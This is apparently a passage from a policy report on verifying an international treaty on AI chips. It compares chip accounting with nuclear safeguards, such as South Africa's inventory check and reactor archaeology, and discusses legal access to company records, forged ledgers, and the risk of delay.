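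By weighing the ingots, inspectors could confirm that the declaration was correct, but they couldn't tell whether South Africa had kept any material back. The IAEA's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* records that the agency's members had asked for a check that the declaration was complete. The inspectors therefore had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country's pilot enrichment plant could have made. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) explains that by September 1993 they had found this amount consistent with the declaration. They were still checking the low-enriched uranium.

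Outsiders can't calculate how accurate this result was, because South Africa declared its inventory to the IAEA but never made the exact figures public, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The amount of uranium in the weapons gives a rough idea of how accurate the inspectors had to be. Each weapon contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so six contained 300 to 360 kilograms. Enough hidden material for one more weapon would have added about 17 percent to that amount. By comparison, a 99 percent cut in computing power allows an error of only 1 percent.

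The inspectors also had an easier task than a chip authority would, and it still took them two years. South Africa had given up its weapons and was cooperating, and the bomb material came from one pilot plant.

### Reconstructing past plutonium production

Where the operator's records are missing or doubtful, inspectors can sometimes get evidence from the plant itself, a method known as nuclear archaeology. In reactors where graphite blocks surround the fuel, neutrons gradually change the isotopes of impurities in the graphite. A sample can therefore show how many neutrons passed through it over the reactor's life, which lets inspectors estimate how much plutonium the reactor made in total.

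*Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) compares the graphite method with measurements of spent fuel. Experiments have established the graphite method's errors, and the method needs no further information about the reactor's history. Spent-fuel measurements do need that information, and the study could only roughly estimate their accuracy. It also considers detecting antineutrinos, particles that a running reactor emits. Antineutrino measurements could be accurate to about 1 percent if inspectors could monitor the whole fuel cycle, and the study puts their overall accuracy in the same general range as that of conventional methods.

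Enrichment plants may hold similar evidence. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) found that radiation leaves measurable damage in PTFE, a plastic used in enrichment equipment. The damage could show whether a plant had made weapons-grade uranium or reactor fuel, even if it had produced only enough for one weapon. But good methods for single plants have not produced a precise world total. The same paper cites an estimate that past production of fissile material is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, enough for about 5,000 nuclear weapons.

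A chip factory probably has no equivalent of the graphite in a nuclear reactor, which inspectors can sample to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has produced. The factory's machines keep electronic logs, which somebody can edit, and the wafers they process are shipped out. An auditor who doubts TSMC's records would have to compare them with another company's records instead of taking a sample from the equipment.

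In some ways, chips are easier to account for than uranium or plutonium. They can't be melted together, most carry serial numbers, and several companies usually record each sale. But they are spread across thousands of sites, and owners can move them by truck.

### Trade secrets and legal access

Suppliers have good reasons to keep their records private. A packaging plant's records would reveal its yields and its customers' product plans, and a memory maker's invoices would reveal its prices. The authority doesn't need most of this information, because it could match chips using serial numbers, dates and company names, and ask for scrap records only where the totals didn't agree. South Africa's confidential declaration is a precedent for showing an inventory to inspectors without publishing it.

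Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns AI chips less sensitive than declarations of how companies use them, which could contain the models themselves. They describe computer clusters that both sides could inspect and guard, so that a lot of data could go in but very little could come out. Such a cluster could compare a supplier's ledger with an owner's declaration and report only the serial numbers that didn't match. Scher and colleagues would let national authorities see their own companies' complete sales records and let international inspectors spot-check small samples.

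No international body could simply demand these records, so each government would have to compel its own companies.

- **United States:** Congress passed a law in 1998 to make companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it could do the same for a chip treaty. If the government also seized chips to move them to monitored sites, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners.
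- **Taiwan:** Its diplomatic status makes it hard for Taiwan to join a treaty, but the IAEA already inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.
- **South Korea:** Companies need government approval to export certain core technologies. A list of memory shipments is not a manufacturing recipe, but yield and process data might count as one. A Korean auditor could avoid the problem by examining the ledgers at home and passing on only the number of stacks.
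- **China:** The Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Whether or not that covers a treaty inspector, access would in practice need the government's consent.

The legal obstacles therefore look manageable in countries that want the agreement, but elsewhere access to company records would depend on political pressure.

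### Forged records

A government that has agreed to open its companies' records could still order the companies to falsify them. Falsifying the records of an Nvidia chip would be difficult because they are held in several countries. If China deleted a chip from a buyer's asset register, TSMC would still have a record of the package and Nvidia a record of the sale.

Huawei's newest chips are a harder case, since Huawei, its foundry and some of its memory suppliers are all in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s. If the Chinese government removed a tenth of that production from every ledger, the records would still agree with each other, but they would omit 88,000 H100-equivalents. Outside estimates are too rough to reveal the omission, as those for 2025 differed by a factor of four.

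Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs make documents harder to forge, because the people who prepare the forgeries might talk. Using the hidden chips would involve more people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, although AI may reduce the number of people such projects need.

Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 50 percent chance of exposing the forgery. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

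1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875, or 87.5 percent

The real chance is probably lower than the calculated one, because a government that kept the secret within a small, loyal group would weaken all three methods at once.

### The cost of delay

If governments put all of this off until they had decided to sign an agreement, the number of chips with no verified location would keep growing, even as old chips became a smaller share of the total. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world stock would increase by about 35 percent even during the draft treaty's 120-day registration period.

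Smaller clusters also become more important as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The longer the authority waited, the smaller the clusters it would have to find, and small clusters are the hardest to find.

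US export regulations generally require companies to keep export records for only five years, so by December 2026 an exporter may already have deleted its records of chips it shipped before December 2021.

But starting early also gives owners time to hide chips once they hear that a register is coming. Scher and colleagues concede that their staged schedule would give states more opportunities to do so. A government could reduce this risk by securing the suppliers' records before it asks owners for declarations.

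An authority could detect later changes to a company's ledger without reading the ledger in advance. Each company would keep its ledger and deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The code reveals almost nothing about a large ledger, but changing a single entry would produce a different code. If the authority later opened the ledger, it could confirm that nobody had altered the file since the deposit, but not that the entries were true to begin with.
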